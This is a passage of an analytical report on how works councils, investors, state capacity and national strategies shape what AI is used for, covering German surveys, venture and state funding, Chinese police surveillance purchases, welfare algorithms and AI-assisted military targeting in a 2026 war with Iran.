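None of these studies is about today's AI. The most detailed evidence on that comes from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), a Weizenbaum Institute survey of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with at least 50 employees. The researchers interviewed a manager at every company and a council member at about half.

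Companies that used AI could name several aims for it. In both surveys, nearly 80 per cent wanted to automate work and make it more efficient. The share that wanted AI assistants to support their staff rose from 42 to 57 per cent. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect a different sample, because most companies in the second survey had not taken part in the first. Many German managers evidently want both automation and assistance, even in firms where workers have a legal voice.

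Among companies that had become more productive through AI, 82 per cent reported using the gains to improve their products and correct errors, 70 per cent to reduce overtime, 68 per cent to create more demanding jobs and 47 per cent to make work less intense. Staff cuts were the least common use, at 40 per cent. About three-quarters of managers saw productivity gains, so roughly 3 in 10 companies using AI had cut staff as a result. No manager reported massive cuts. Managers have reason to stress the uses that their staff would welcome, and the percentages don't measure the scale of each change, so a company that dismissed fifty people and corrected a few errors would count under both headings.

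The survey cannot show whether councils produced this pattern, because every company in it had one. American figures do not settle the question either. In a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2023–24, about 27 per cent of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, and about 5 per cent said it had changed their number of employees. But the Census Bureau surveyed firms of all sizes, including very small ones, more than a year before the German survey, and asked about effects rather than aims. The figures therefore do not establish that American firms are more reluctant than German ones to cut jobs.

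Even where a council exists, management often does not involve it. In 2025, 53 per cent of councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35 per cent took part in planning it, which is when managers make the main design choices. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe the remaining companies as conflict-ridden, because councils there have to fight for rights that the law already gives them. Only 17 per cent of councils had used their right to an outside expert on AI. Studies that compare workplaces with and without councils include passive councils, so they may underestimate what an active one can do.

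Works agreements specifically about AI are still uncommon but spreading. Four companies had one in 2024, and 31 had one in 2025. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase isn't just due to a change in which companies took part. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, lists topics such an agreement might cover, including how the company introduces and changes AI systems, staff training, limits on monitoring, and the council's right to check compliance. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) credit the group works council at Deutsche Telekom with an important influence on that company's AI rules. Telekom is an internationally known example with an unusually well-organised council, so it is a poor guide to the average firm.

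Works councils and employers often disagree about which software the rules cover. In 2025, 28 per cent of council members reported disputes over what counts as AI, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Works Constitution Act mentions AI in three provisions without defining it. The council's presumed right to an expert at the company's expense depends on whether the software counts as AI.

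### The technology and the law are both changing

AI can also remove the conditions that make a council possible. German law lets employees elect a council for a workplace with its own management. Some delivery companies run whole cities through an app, with no manager on site. In March 2025 a labour court in Cologne ruled that such a delivery area cannot elect its own council, because instructions from an app do not amount to local management. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes the ruling as part of a consistent trend in the regional courts. The riders may still be able to vote for a council at a larger unit of the company, but its members could be in another city. If a study finds less worker protection in firms managed by algorithms, weak representation may therefore be a result of the algorithmic management rather than its cause.

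Employers want to change the council's powers by law. *Positionspapier KI in der Arbeitswelt*, from the regional textile employers' association Südwesttextil, calls for a narrower right over monitoring technology. According to the news report *Arbeitgeber* (2026), employers also demanded limits on councils' participation in certain cases in September 2026, so that companies could act more freely in crises and reorganisations. The metalworkers' union replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger (Rhein-Zeitung, *IG Metall*, 2026).

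The German government wanted to make it easier and quicker for companies to introduce AI without abolishing works councils' rights, and according to Covington it expected employers and unions to propose how. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that by December 2026 the two sides had agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities, but not about the role of codetermination, which the theory of coordinated economies treats as a shared strength.

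According to Schulze (2026), in *Der Minister gibt, der Minister nimmt*, the labour minister has drafted a separate bill that strengthens codetermination but lets employers use fixed-term contracts for longer. The change to fixed-term contracts could matter more for AI, because an employer who expects software to take over a job in a few years could hire someone for a fixed term and let the contract run out. The council would then have no dismissal to oppose, and θ for that job would be close to zero.

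Better evidence on councils and AI is some years away. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project began in November 2025 and runs until September 2028. It combines administrative records of German firms with new surveys of employers to find out how councils affect the kinds of AI that firms adopt and what they use it for. If parliament changes the law before the project ends, the researchers may find it harder to separate the effect of councils from that of the reform.

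## Does the source of money change what AI is built to do?

A works council can bargain only over systems that a developer has already built. Developers often spend money for years before their customers cover the cost, so investors can influence a system long before the employees who will work with it can.

### Return, time and other aims

Investors differ in the return they demand, the time they allow and what they want besides profit. Suppose a project costs 100 now and returns 20 a year for eight years. An investor who requires an annual return of *r* divides a payment due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, because money invested elsewhere would have grown in the meantime. The project is then worth

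20/(1 + *r*) + 20/(1 + *r*)² + … + 20/(1 + *r*)⁸ − 100.

At a required return of 5 per cent, the project is worth about 29 more than it costs, and at 15 per cent it is worth about 10 less. Investors would fund it only if they required a return below about 11.8 per cent, so it could attract patient capital but not impatient capital.

An investor who needs the money back after four years has received only 80 by then, and makes a loss unless somebody buys the stake. Where stock markets are active, there is often a buyer, so short-term investors can still finance slow projects. Other aims can also change the decision. If a city government requires a 15 per cent return but values the local jobs at 3 a year, it counts the yearly benefit as 23 instead of 20, and the project is worth about 3 more than it costs.

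Nothing in this arithmetic favours assisting workers over replacing them, and nobody has established that AI which assists takes longer to pay off.

### American investors and distant returns

American investors have financed AI companies through enormous losses, despite their reputation for impatience. Anthropic's share prospectus reported $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A net loss can include non-cash accounting charges, so Anthropic may have spent much less than this. Its revenue was also growing very fast. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025, followed by $11.5 billion in a single quarter.

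An investor can demand a high return and still tolerate years of losses. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a one-in-five chance of returning 2,000 after eight years, and otherwise returns nothing. At a required return of 15 per cent a year, it is worth about 31 more than it costs. Such an investor would fund this project and turn down the steady one that returns 20 a year. A high required return may therefore steer developers towards products with huge potential markets, such as a model for all office work, and away from a modest tool for hospital pharmacists.

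The largest American spenders have relied mainly on cash from their existing businesses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their plans for capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
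| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies' October spending plans total $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). In July, *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reported that the investments were starting to show returns. But by the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Technology companies also increasingly rely on debt to pay for the expansion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

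Debt could affect which applications these companies favour. A shareholder gains if a risky product succeeds, while a lender receives the same interest either way and mostly wants reliable repayment. Lenders might therefore prefer a data centre whose customers have signed long contracts to one built for experiments. This is a reasonable guess, but spending totals cannot confirm it.

Shareholders have become nervous too. On 30 October 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 2.9 per cent, partly because of the spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. Yet all four companies' spending plans were larger in October than in January, and Microsoft's latest cut, of $5 billion, was due to late deliveries. Shareholder pressure has not prevented very large investments with distant returns, at least in this industry.

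### What venture capital pays for

Spending on data centres is a poor guide to what AI is built to do, because the same chips can run an advertising system or a coding assistant. Venture capital figures are more detailed. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI firms received $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61 per cent of all venture capital worldwide. About 42 per cent of that $258.7 billion went to "IT infrastructure and hosting", a category that includes developers of general models, such as Anthropic and xAI. Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology received $20 billion.

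Between 2012 and 2022, AI investors put $147.4 billion into transport and self-driving vehicles, more than into any other application. Firms in the United States and China received 94 per cent of that money. Two countries with very different financial systems thus backed the same application, which is hard to explain if the type of investor determines what gets funded.

American firms also receive money from foreign investors. Of the $194 billion they received in 2025, the OECD traced $124 billion to American investors and could not identify the home country of investors who supplied another $36 billion. Even if all of the unidentified money was American, about $34 billion came from abroad. This figure is rough because the OECD divides each deal equally among its investors' countries.

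Researchers have also studied companies backed by Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises start-ups. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) matched these companies to work tasks and found that they were not concentrated on tasks that workers wanted to automate, even those that experts thought AI could do. *JobBench* (2026) found that, compared with academic papers on AI agents, the start-ups focused more on customer service and financial management, which it describes as more lucrative.

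Both results are descriptive. Founders may have chosen these markets before they met an investor. A start-up in customer service may sell tools that help staff or replace them. Neither comparison includes similar start-ups with more patient funders.

### Chinese guidance funds and banks

In China, governments act as venture capitalists through *guidance funds*, public funds that invest in industries the state wants to promote and try to attract other investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,863 of these funds, which had $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. Most of the money passed through intermediate funds, so the study traced it through up to four layers of ownership. It found that the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The four big American companies plan to spend about four times as much in 2026 alone,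 though on data centres and equipment rather than shares in start-ups.

Government and private funds invest in similar industries, which is some evidence that state money does not change what developers build. AI firms received 23 per cent of the government funds' money and 21 per cent of the private funds' money, and four of the top five industries were the same for both. However, these industries are too broad to rule out a difference in purpose. For example, a company that sells face recognition to the police and one that sells payroll software may both count as software firms.

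The funds differed more in the places and firms they chose. Private funds clustered in rich coastal regions, while government funds also invested in poorer inland ones. By the time of the investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then increased their output faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but still produced less in total. Many guidance funds have rules that encourage or require local investment, so the state's other aims affected where AI firms got money. The study does not show that these aims changed what the firms made.

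In about 71 per cent of AI firms that received both government and private investment, the government invested first. Private investors may treat a government stake as a sign that officials will support the firm, or they may prefer older companies. Beraja and colleagues present these patterns as descriptive.

China's newest fund is designed to invest for the long term. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that it will last 20 years and put at least 70 per cent of its capital into young companies. The central government is providing 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), and officials hope to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). About nine-tenths would have to come from other investors, who may want returns sooner. The first preliminary agreements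 covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and AI, among other fields. The state has thus favoured strategic technologies over consumer products, although "AI" here could mean almost any application.

*China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, links the fund to factory automation. Over ten years, China's share of the world's new industrial robots rose from about a fifth to more than half. The fund cannot have caused that increase, which came before its launch.

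In 2025 Chinese authorities also expanded central-bank relending for technology, according to Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out USD138 Billion VC Tech Fund*. Under such schemes, the central bank lends to commercial banks at low interest so that they can lend to favoured kinds of companies. These loans may suit factory automation better than model development, because a bank can repossess a robot from a borrower who defaults but not a software team's knowledge. Testing this would require loan records that show what the borrowers bought.

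The US federal government also owns stakes in a growing number of companies, and OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

### Gulf funds and European companies

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, often from oil and gas. It can wait a long time for returns because it has no outside savers who might withdraw their money. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, is a partner of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a data-centre venture that NeuronFeed values at $500 billion, with $100 billion committed for immediate use. Those figures cover the whole venture, not MGX's share. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. An investor with minority stakes in two competing developers of general models is probably betting on the technology as a whole, not choosing its applications.

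Gulf governments have had a more visible effect on where AI is built and which languages it handles than on what it is built to do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, observed in 2024 that the cost of computing had made the region an unavoidable partner for developers who needed huge sums. Abu Dhabi has since agreed to host a large data-centre project with OpenAI, and state-backed organisations in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have built Arabic language models. A ministry, a bank or a censor could all use an Arabic model, so its language is weak evidence of its purpose.

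AI firms in the European Union raised $15.8 billion of venture capital in 2025, about a twelfth of the American total. But European companies and governments also pay for AI from their own budgets. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of all kinds in the EU reached as much as €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year. Many established companies borrow from banks, but loans are a poor fit for a young developer with no steady income or equipment to offer as security.

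Corporate investors often have a use for AI in their own business. When the chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in 2025, the two companies also agreed to work on AI for ASML's products and operations. Microsoft had bought a smaller stake a year earlier, with a plan to develop applications for European governments, according to the AI Now Institute. These are the clearest cases of investments that came with plans for particular applications. But Mistral kept developing general models, and it might have sought the same customers without these investors.

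Companies with similar access to finance can also make opposite choices. Schneider Electric and Teleperformance are both French and listed in Paris. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Schneider Electric AI assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports. They also describe how Teleperformance, a call-centre company, used cameras and software to watch employees working at home in Colombia and sent managers screenshots of suspected violations.

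The technology may explain why such different funders support similar systems. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that developers improve models mainly by adding computing power and data, which favours large, well-capitalised organisations. His argument is conceptual, but it would explain why American companies and Gulf states both pay for data centres. In *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*, Eesley puts more weight on universities, accelerators and networks of founders than on whether money is public or private. He relies largely on success stories such as Silicon Valley, and he explains how research becomes a business but doesn't address whether that business replaces workers.

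### Do large investments push developers to replace workers?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that the size of the investment in AI will push developers towards replacing labour. He considers this the obvious way to profit from the investment, apart from charging for chatbots (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). He also claims that companies investing roughly a trillion dollars are betting on AI that does people's work much more cheaply (Fortune, 2025).

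At least one start-up openly aims for the full automation of work. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced that the company would build training environments for this purpose, and described the potential market as the $18 trillion that American workers earn each year, or about $60 trillion worldwide. The announcement is direct evidence of this company's purpose, but not of what larger developers intend.

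A rough calculation shows why Hinton's argument is plausible. If the four American companies must earn 15 per cent a year on $740 billion of spending, and the equipment lasts six years, they would need about $196 billion a year, not counting running costs. That equals about 1 per cent of American pay, or 815 million subscriptions at $20 a month. If they spent $740 billion every year, they would need about $1.2 trillion a year after six years. Consumer chatbot fees could hardly cover that, since it would take nearly 5 billion subscriptions.

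Advertising could cover some of it, since Alphabet and Meta already earn most of their revenue from ads and can use AI to sell more of them. OpenAI's consumer business may also give it a financial advantage over Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026).

Businesses may also pay for AI that assists workers. Measured by current pay, making every American worker 10 per cent more productive would be worth about as much as replacing a tenth of them, or $1.8 trillion a year. The size of the wage bill therefore does not determine whether developers will build AI to assist workers or to replace them. Replacement may still be easier to sell, because an employer can see the saved salary in the accounts, whereas extra output is worth nothing until somebody buys it.

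Total pay is also a poor guide to developers' revenue. If several rival models can do a $50,000 job for $3,000 in running costs, competition will push the price towards $3,000, and employers or their customers will keep most of the saving. Developers could then replace many workers and still earn less than their investors expected.

Critics also ask why investors would neglect profitable assistive tools. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites Joshua Gans's objection that nobody has clearly identified a market failure for governments to correct. Acemoglu and colleagues point to the incentive to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, but they call the evidence on where AI investment goes anecdotal.

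They also mention that even patient investors may see little point in paying for tools that help people if they expect AI to match human abilities within a few years. Suppose the project that returns 20 a year assists electricians, and a patient investor expects robots to make it useless after three years. At a required return of 5 per cent, those three years of returns are worth about 54, far less than the project's cost of 100, so the investor would turn it down.

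Firms' expectations about each other could also be self-fulfilling. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical model, assisting workers is more profitable when customers spend more, and their spending depends partly on wages. Suppose assistance earns a firm 5 per cent of its sales, while automation would save it 8 in wages. If other firms keep their staff and its sales are 200, assistance earns 10 and is the better choice. If other firms automate and its sales fall to 120, assistance earns only 6, so the firm automates too. In the model, either outcome can sustain itself when the possible wage savings are neither very small nor very large. The model has not been tested against data, but it suggests that two countries with equally patient investors could still end up using AI for different purposes.

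## How do a state's aims and abilities change what AI is used for?

Governments buy AI as well as invest in it, and they do not need it to earn a profit. A police force may pay for software that finds a face in a crowd, and a welfare office may pay for software that finds people who have never claimed a benefit they are owed. These purchases depend on both what a government wants and what it can do, but people discussing "authoritarian AI" often conflate the two.

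State capacity differs from *regime type*, which describes how rulers gain and lose power and what courts, journalists and opponents can stop them from doing. An accurate population register lets a government pay child benefit automatically, and it also lets the police find a dissident's relatives. A government without one will do both badly, whether or not it holds free elections. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), similarly argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on institutional capacity and the strength of civil society.

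### A comparison of thirty developing countries

Filgueiras (2022), in *The politics of AI*, compared 30 developing countries and found that authoritarian ones did better at producing AI development outcomes. He used a method called fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a group such as "authoritarian" or "successful in AI". If *a* is a country's score for authoritarianism and *s* its score for success, researchers usually measure how well the rule "authoritarian countries succeed" fits by

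(sum of the smaller of *a* and *s* in each country) ÷ (sum of *a* over all countries).

Suppose one country has *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, and another has *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.9. The fit is 1.2 ÷ 1.4, or 0.86. If the researcher lowers the first country's authoritarianism score to 0.6, the fit becomes perfect, although nothing in the country has changed. Results from this method can therefore depend heavily on how the researcher sets the scores, which is hard to check with only 30 countries.

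The sample also leaves out the established rich democracies. If its more authoritarian governments were also richer or better organised, capacity could explain the result. The outcome measured was how far AI had developed, so a country that used it to diagnose tuberculosis could score the same as one that used it to track journalists.

### What Chinese police buy after unrest

Comparing places within one country holds the regime constant. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. They collected 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. The team also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for deals with 7,837 Chinese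 facial-recognition AI firms, and found 28,023 signed by police and other public security bodies.

Public security bodies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. An increase of about 18 incidents (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.7 more contracts (0.20 standard deviations). The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so even this modest increase in purchases required a large outbreak. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and fell back a few months after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

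The same bodies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after a police force acquired the AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of its hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. In the terms used for private firms, the police automated some of the watching and hired people to interpret the results.

A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for local output, population and government revenue. They used the weather to account for causes they could not measure. For each day, they recorded whether there was unrest somewhere else in China, as a sign that people were ready to protest. They then used 18 local weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, to predict whether unrest would also break out in a given prefecture. They added up the predictions for each quarter and checked whether police bought more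 AI after quarters with more predicted unrest. Police cannot control the weather, so a link between predicted unrest and AI purchases is better evidence of cause and effect than a link between actual unrest and purchases.

This method gave a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. That figure is safer to quote, and it is close to the simple estimate.

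The method also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through local unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that weather alone, without information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, which makes it unlikely that storms led to purchases by damaging equipment or budgets. The assumption could still fail because neighbouring prefectures share their weather, so police in one city may buy cameras in response to unrest that the same clear weather encouraged in the next.

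### Do the purchases reduce unrest?

Places with the most unrest buy the most AI, so a simple comparison would make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where the police already own more AI. They estimated

unrest = *b*₁ × AI stock + *b*₂ × favourable weather + *b*₃ × (favourable weather × AI stock),

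along with controls for each prefecture and quarter. All quantities are in standard deviations. They found that *b*₂ was about 0.92 and *b*₃ about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, favourable weather thus raises unrest by 0.92, and in one with a stock one standard deviation higher, by 0.69, or a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras, while cameras alone had no such effect.

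This is the weaker half of the study. In two of the four versions, *b*₃ is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues also checked AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which should not affect protests, and found a small and insignificant effect of −0.04. That is reassuring, but assuming the two estimates are independent, the gap between −0.23 and −0.04 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

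Past unrest, police hiring and local officials' prospects of promotion did not explain the result, but other differences might, such as better informants or tougher commanders in the police forces that buy AI. The incidents come from news reports, so if the officials who buy surveillance software also keep protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall even if actual unrest does not. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

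A study of one country also cannot show that autocracy is what links unrest to surveillance. In August 2024, within days of the first riots in several English towns, British prime minister Keir Starmer announced wider use of facial recognition. Four years earlier, an English court had ruled that the South Wales police had used the technology unlawfully, in a case brought by a man whose face they had scanned. A democracy may want the same tool for similar reasons but face limits on its use that a Chinese prefecture does not.

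### From police contracts to shop software

Beraja and colleagues also followed the firms that won the contracts. They called a contract politically motivated if a public security body signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for governments. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and they became more likely to start exporting afterwards. Firms without contracts did not release less software as a result.

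Winning any government contract might help a firm, so Beraja and colleagues also made a comparison with firms whose first contract came from a different kind of public body in a place with as much unrest. The public security contracts still led to about 10 more products. When they controlled for the firm's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to 4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They consider that control too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. The same comparison using unrest predicted from the weather gave a clearer estimate of about 4. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The motive is also inferred from timing, and the program that sorted the software by type of customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time.

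Contracts may also help firms by giving them data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared firms that had all won public security contracts, some in prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person and some in prefectures with few. A firm that works for a city with many cameras can train its algorithms on far more video of faces, then use them in a product that tracks shoppers in a store. Over three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (20 per cent more than before the contract) and 2.9 more government products (52 per cent more).

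Firms with data-rich contracts were already older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. Controlling for age, capital and earlier software hardly changed the result. Beraja and colleagues inferred the role of data indirectly, because they counted cameras rather than the video firms received.

This evidence is also relevant to what private companies use AI for. A shop manager in Shanghai who buys software to track customers may have no political aim, but the software may be cheap and good partly because the police wanted to identify protesters. The earlier comparison of Chinese government and private investment funds found little difference in the industries they backed, so the state seems to have influenced what developers made more directly as a customer than as an investor.

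### Would language models follow the same pattern?

The contracts end in 2019, before chatbots came into wide use, and what held for facial recognition may not hold for language models. Face-recognition developers need many images of the same people from different angles. Police cameras supply these, and private firms have few substitutes. Developers train language models largely on public text, so a police contract gives them less data that they could not get elsewhere. The party also has reason to worry about what a chatbot tells its users, which is not a concern with software that only matches faces. Political control could therefore hold back Chinese language models even if it helped Chinese facial recognition.

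A language model can read millions of messages or complaints, which used to take thousands of censors and clerks. It is less clear whether it can also predict who will cause trouble. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos accepts that digital surveillance can identify opponents and discourage people from speaking, but argues that large-scale prediction faces a binding constraint.

A system that predicts who will organise a protest can flag far more other people than organisers, because organisers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents will organise a protest next year, and the system classifies 99 per cent of both organisers and other residents correctly. It will flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 people who would have done nothing. The police will create new grievances if they detain everyone on the list, but they will miss more organisers if they raise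 the threshold to shorten it. This is less of a problem when a camera recognises a known activist at a station, because the police have already decided whom to look for.

### American targeting in the war on Iran

Elected governments also build systems for coercion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and finds features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* lists the systems, which include facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces, a policing platform in Xinjiang, and Lavender, which the Israeli military uses to identify suspected militants. Six chosen cases cannot show how common such features are, but the comparison does identify a weakness shared by democracies, where security and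 military bodies often escape formal oversight.

The largest recent example is the American use of AI in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons to use on them. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

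Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat who studies surveillance technology, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the systems were deployed to increase a number that commanders could count every day, and the software could not measure whether the war was achieving its purpose. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

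General-purpose language models were also used, although reports differ on how. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the government has also said that it used xAI's Grok for strikes on Iran. The government said this while defending an xAI data centre in a lawsuit, so it had reason to stress Grok's military value.

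On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation said it was not, and that people had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school (summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*, 2026).

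Later reports described a larger role for AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). The Pentagon had released no findings when Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, and its inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

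These accounts are compatible, since Maven may have recommended a site from an old record and an officer may have approved it without checking. The US had once classified the building as a naval facility. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems holding the information were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds, citing CNN, that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored to save time.

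Outdated records have led to mistaken strikes without AI, so a slower campaign might not have spared the school. But the pace made checking harder. If an analyst needs half an hour to recheck a target, rechecking 1,000 targets in a day takes 500 hours of work, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Buying software to propose targets takes a military less time than training people to reject them. The United States has immense state capacity by most measures, yet it failed at the ordinary administrative task of keeping a record up to date and getting it to the person who needed it.

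### Public services in capable states

Estonia is a democracy of about 1.4 million people whose public bodies have exchanged records through a shared digital system since 2001. Its farm agency uses satellite images and machine learning to check whether subsidised grassland has been mown, which reduces the need to send inspectors. Its unemployment fund uses a model to estimate who is likely to stay out of work, so that counsellors can spend more time with them. Both uses depend on records that a less organised state would not have. For much of the data held about them, Estonians can also look up which officials have viewed it.

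Singapore's government is at least as capable, but a single party has ruled since 1959. Its health service has developed AI that screens photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for disease. Its police had more than 90,000 cameras in public places by 2021 and planned to have over 200,000 by around 2030. A capable state can easily give existing data a second purpose, as Singapore did with its Covid contact-tracing system, which did not use AI. Ministers had promised to use the data only for tracing infections. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could use it in criminal investigations, and after public anger, parliament limited this to serious crimes such as murder.

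A capable administration can also find out that a system does not work. Amsterdam developed a model called Slimme Check ("smart check") to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and tried to remove bias against particular groups before using it. The city abandoned the model after a 2023 trial on real applications, in which the bias returned in a different form and the model did no better than caseworkers.

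The Indian state of Telangana had a similar aim but checked far less. It linked government databases in a system called Samagra Vedika, which uses machine learning to estimate whether records belong to the same person. The state used the system to find households too well off for subsidised food. Between 2014 and 2019 it cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards, partly on this basis and often without visiting the household. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that a widow had lost her card because the system confused her husband, a rickshaw driver, with a car owner who had a similar name. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations again. Officials found that about 15,000 of the first 206,000 or so households they re-examined, or 7.5 per cent, were entitled to the food.

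Amsterdam and Telangana both have elected governments, and both wanted to stop payments to people who did not qualify. Regime type therefore cannot explain why Amsterdam tested its model against caseworkers before relying on it, while Telangana left poor families to prove that the computer was wrong.

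## What do national AI strategies say AI is for, and does practice follow?

Amsterdam and Telangana built their welfare systems to solve local problems, and neither needed a national AI strategy to do so. Canada released the first such strategy in 2017, and 95 countries had one by the end of 2025, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Ministers write these documents for voters, investors and rival governments as well as for their own officials.

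### What seven governments want

The table below compares the main AI policy texts of seven governments. The American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and the Chinese text is the "AI Plus" directive that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The others are the European Commission's Apply AI strategy (October 2025), Japan's first AI Basic Plan (December 2025), South Korea's current AI programme, Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) and the IndiaAI Mission (March 2024).

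| Government | Main stated purpose | Numerical target | Money or powers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Global dominance" in AI, led by private companies | None for adoption | Federal purchasing, and grants that take account of states' AI rules | Retraining; AI should complement their work |
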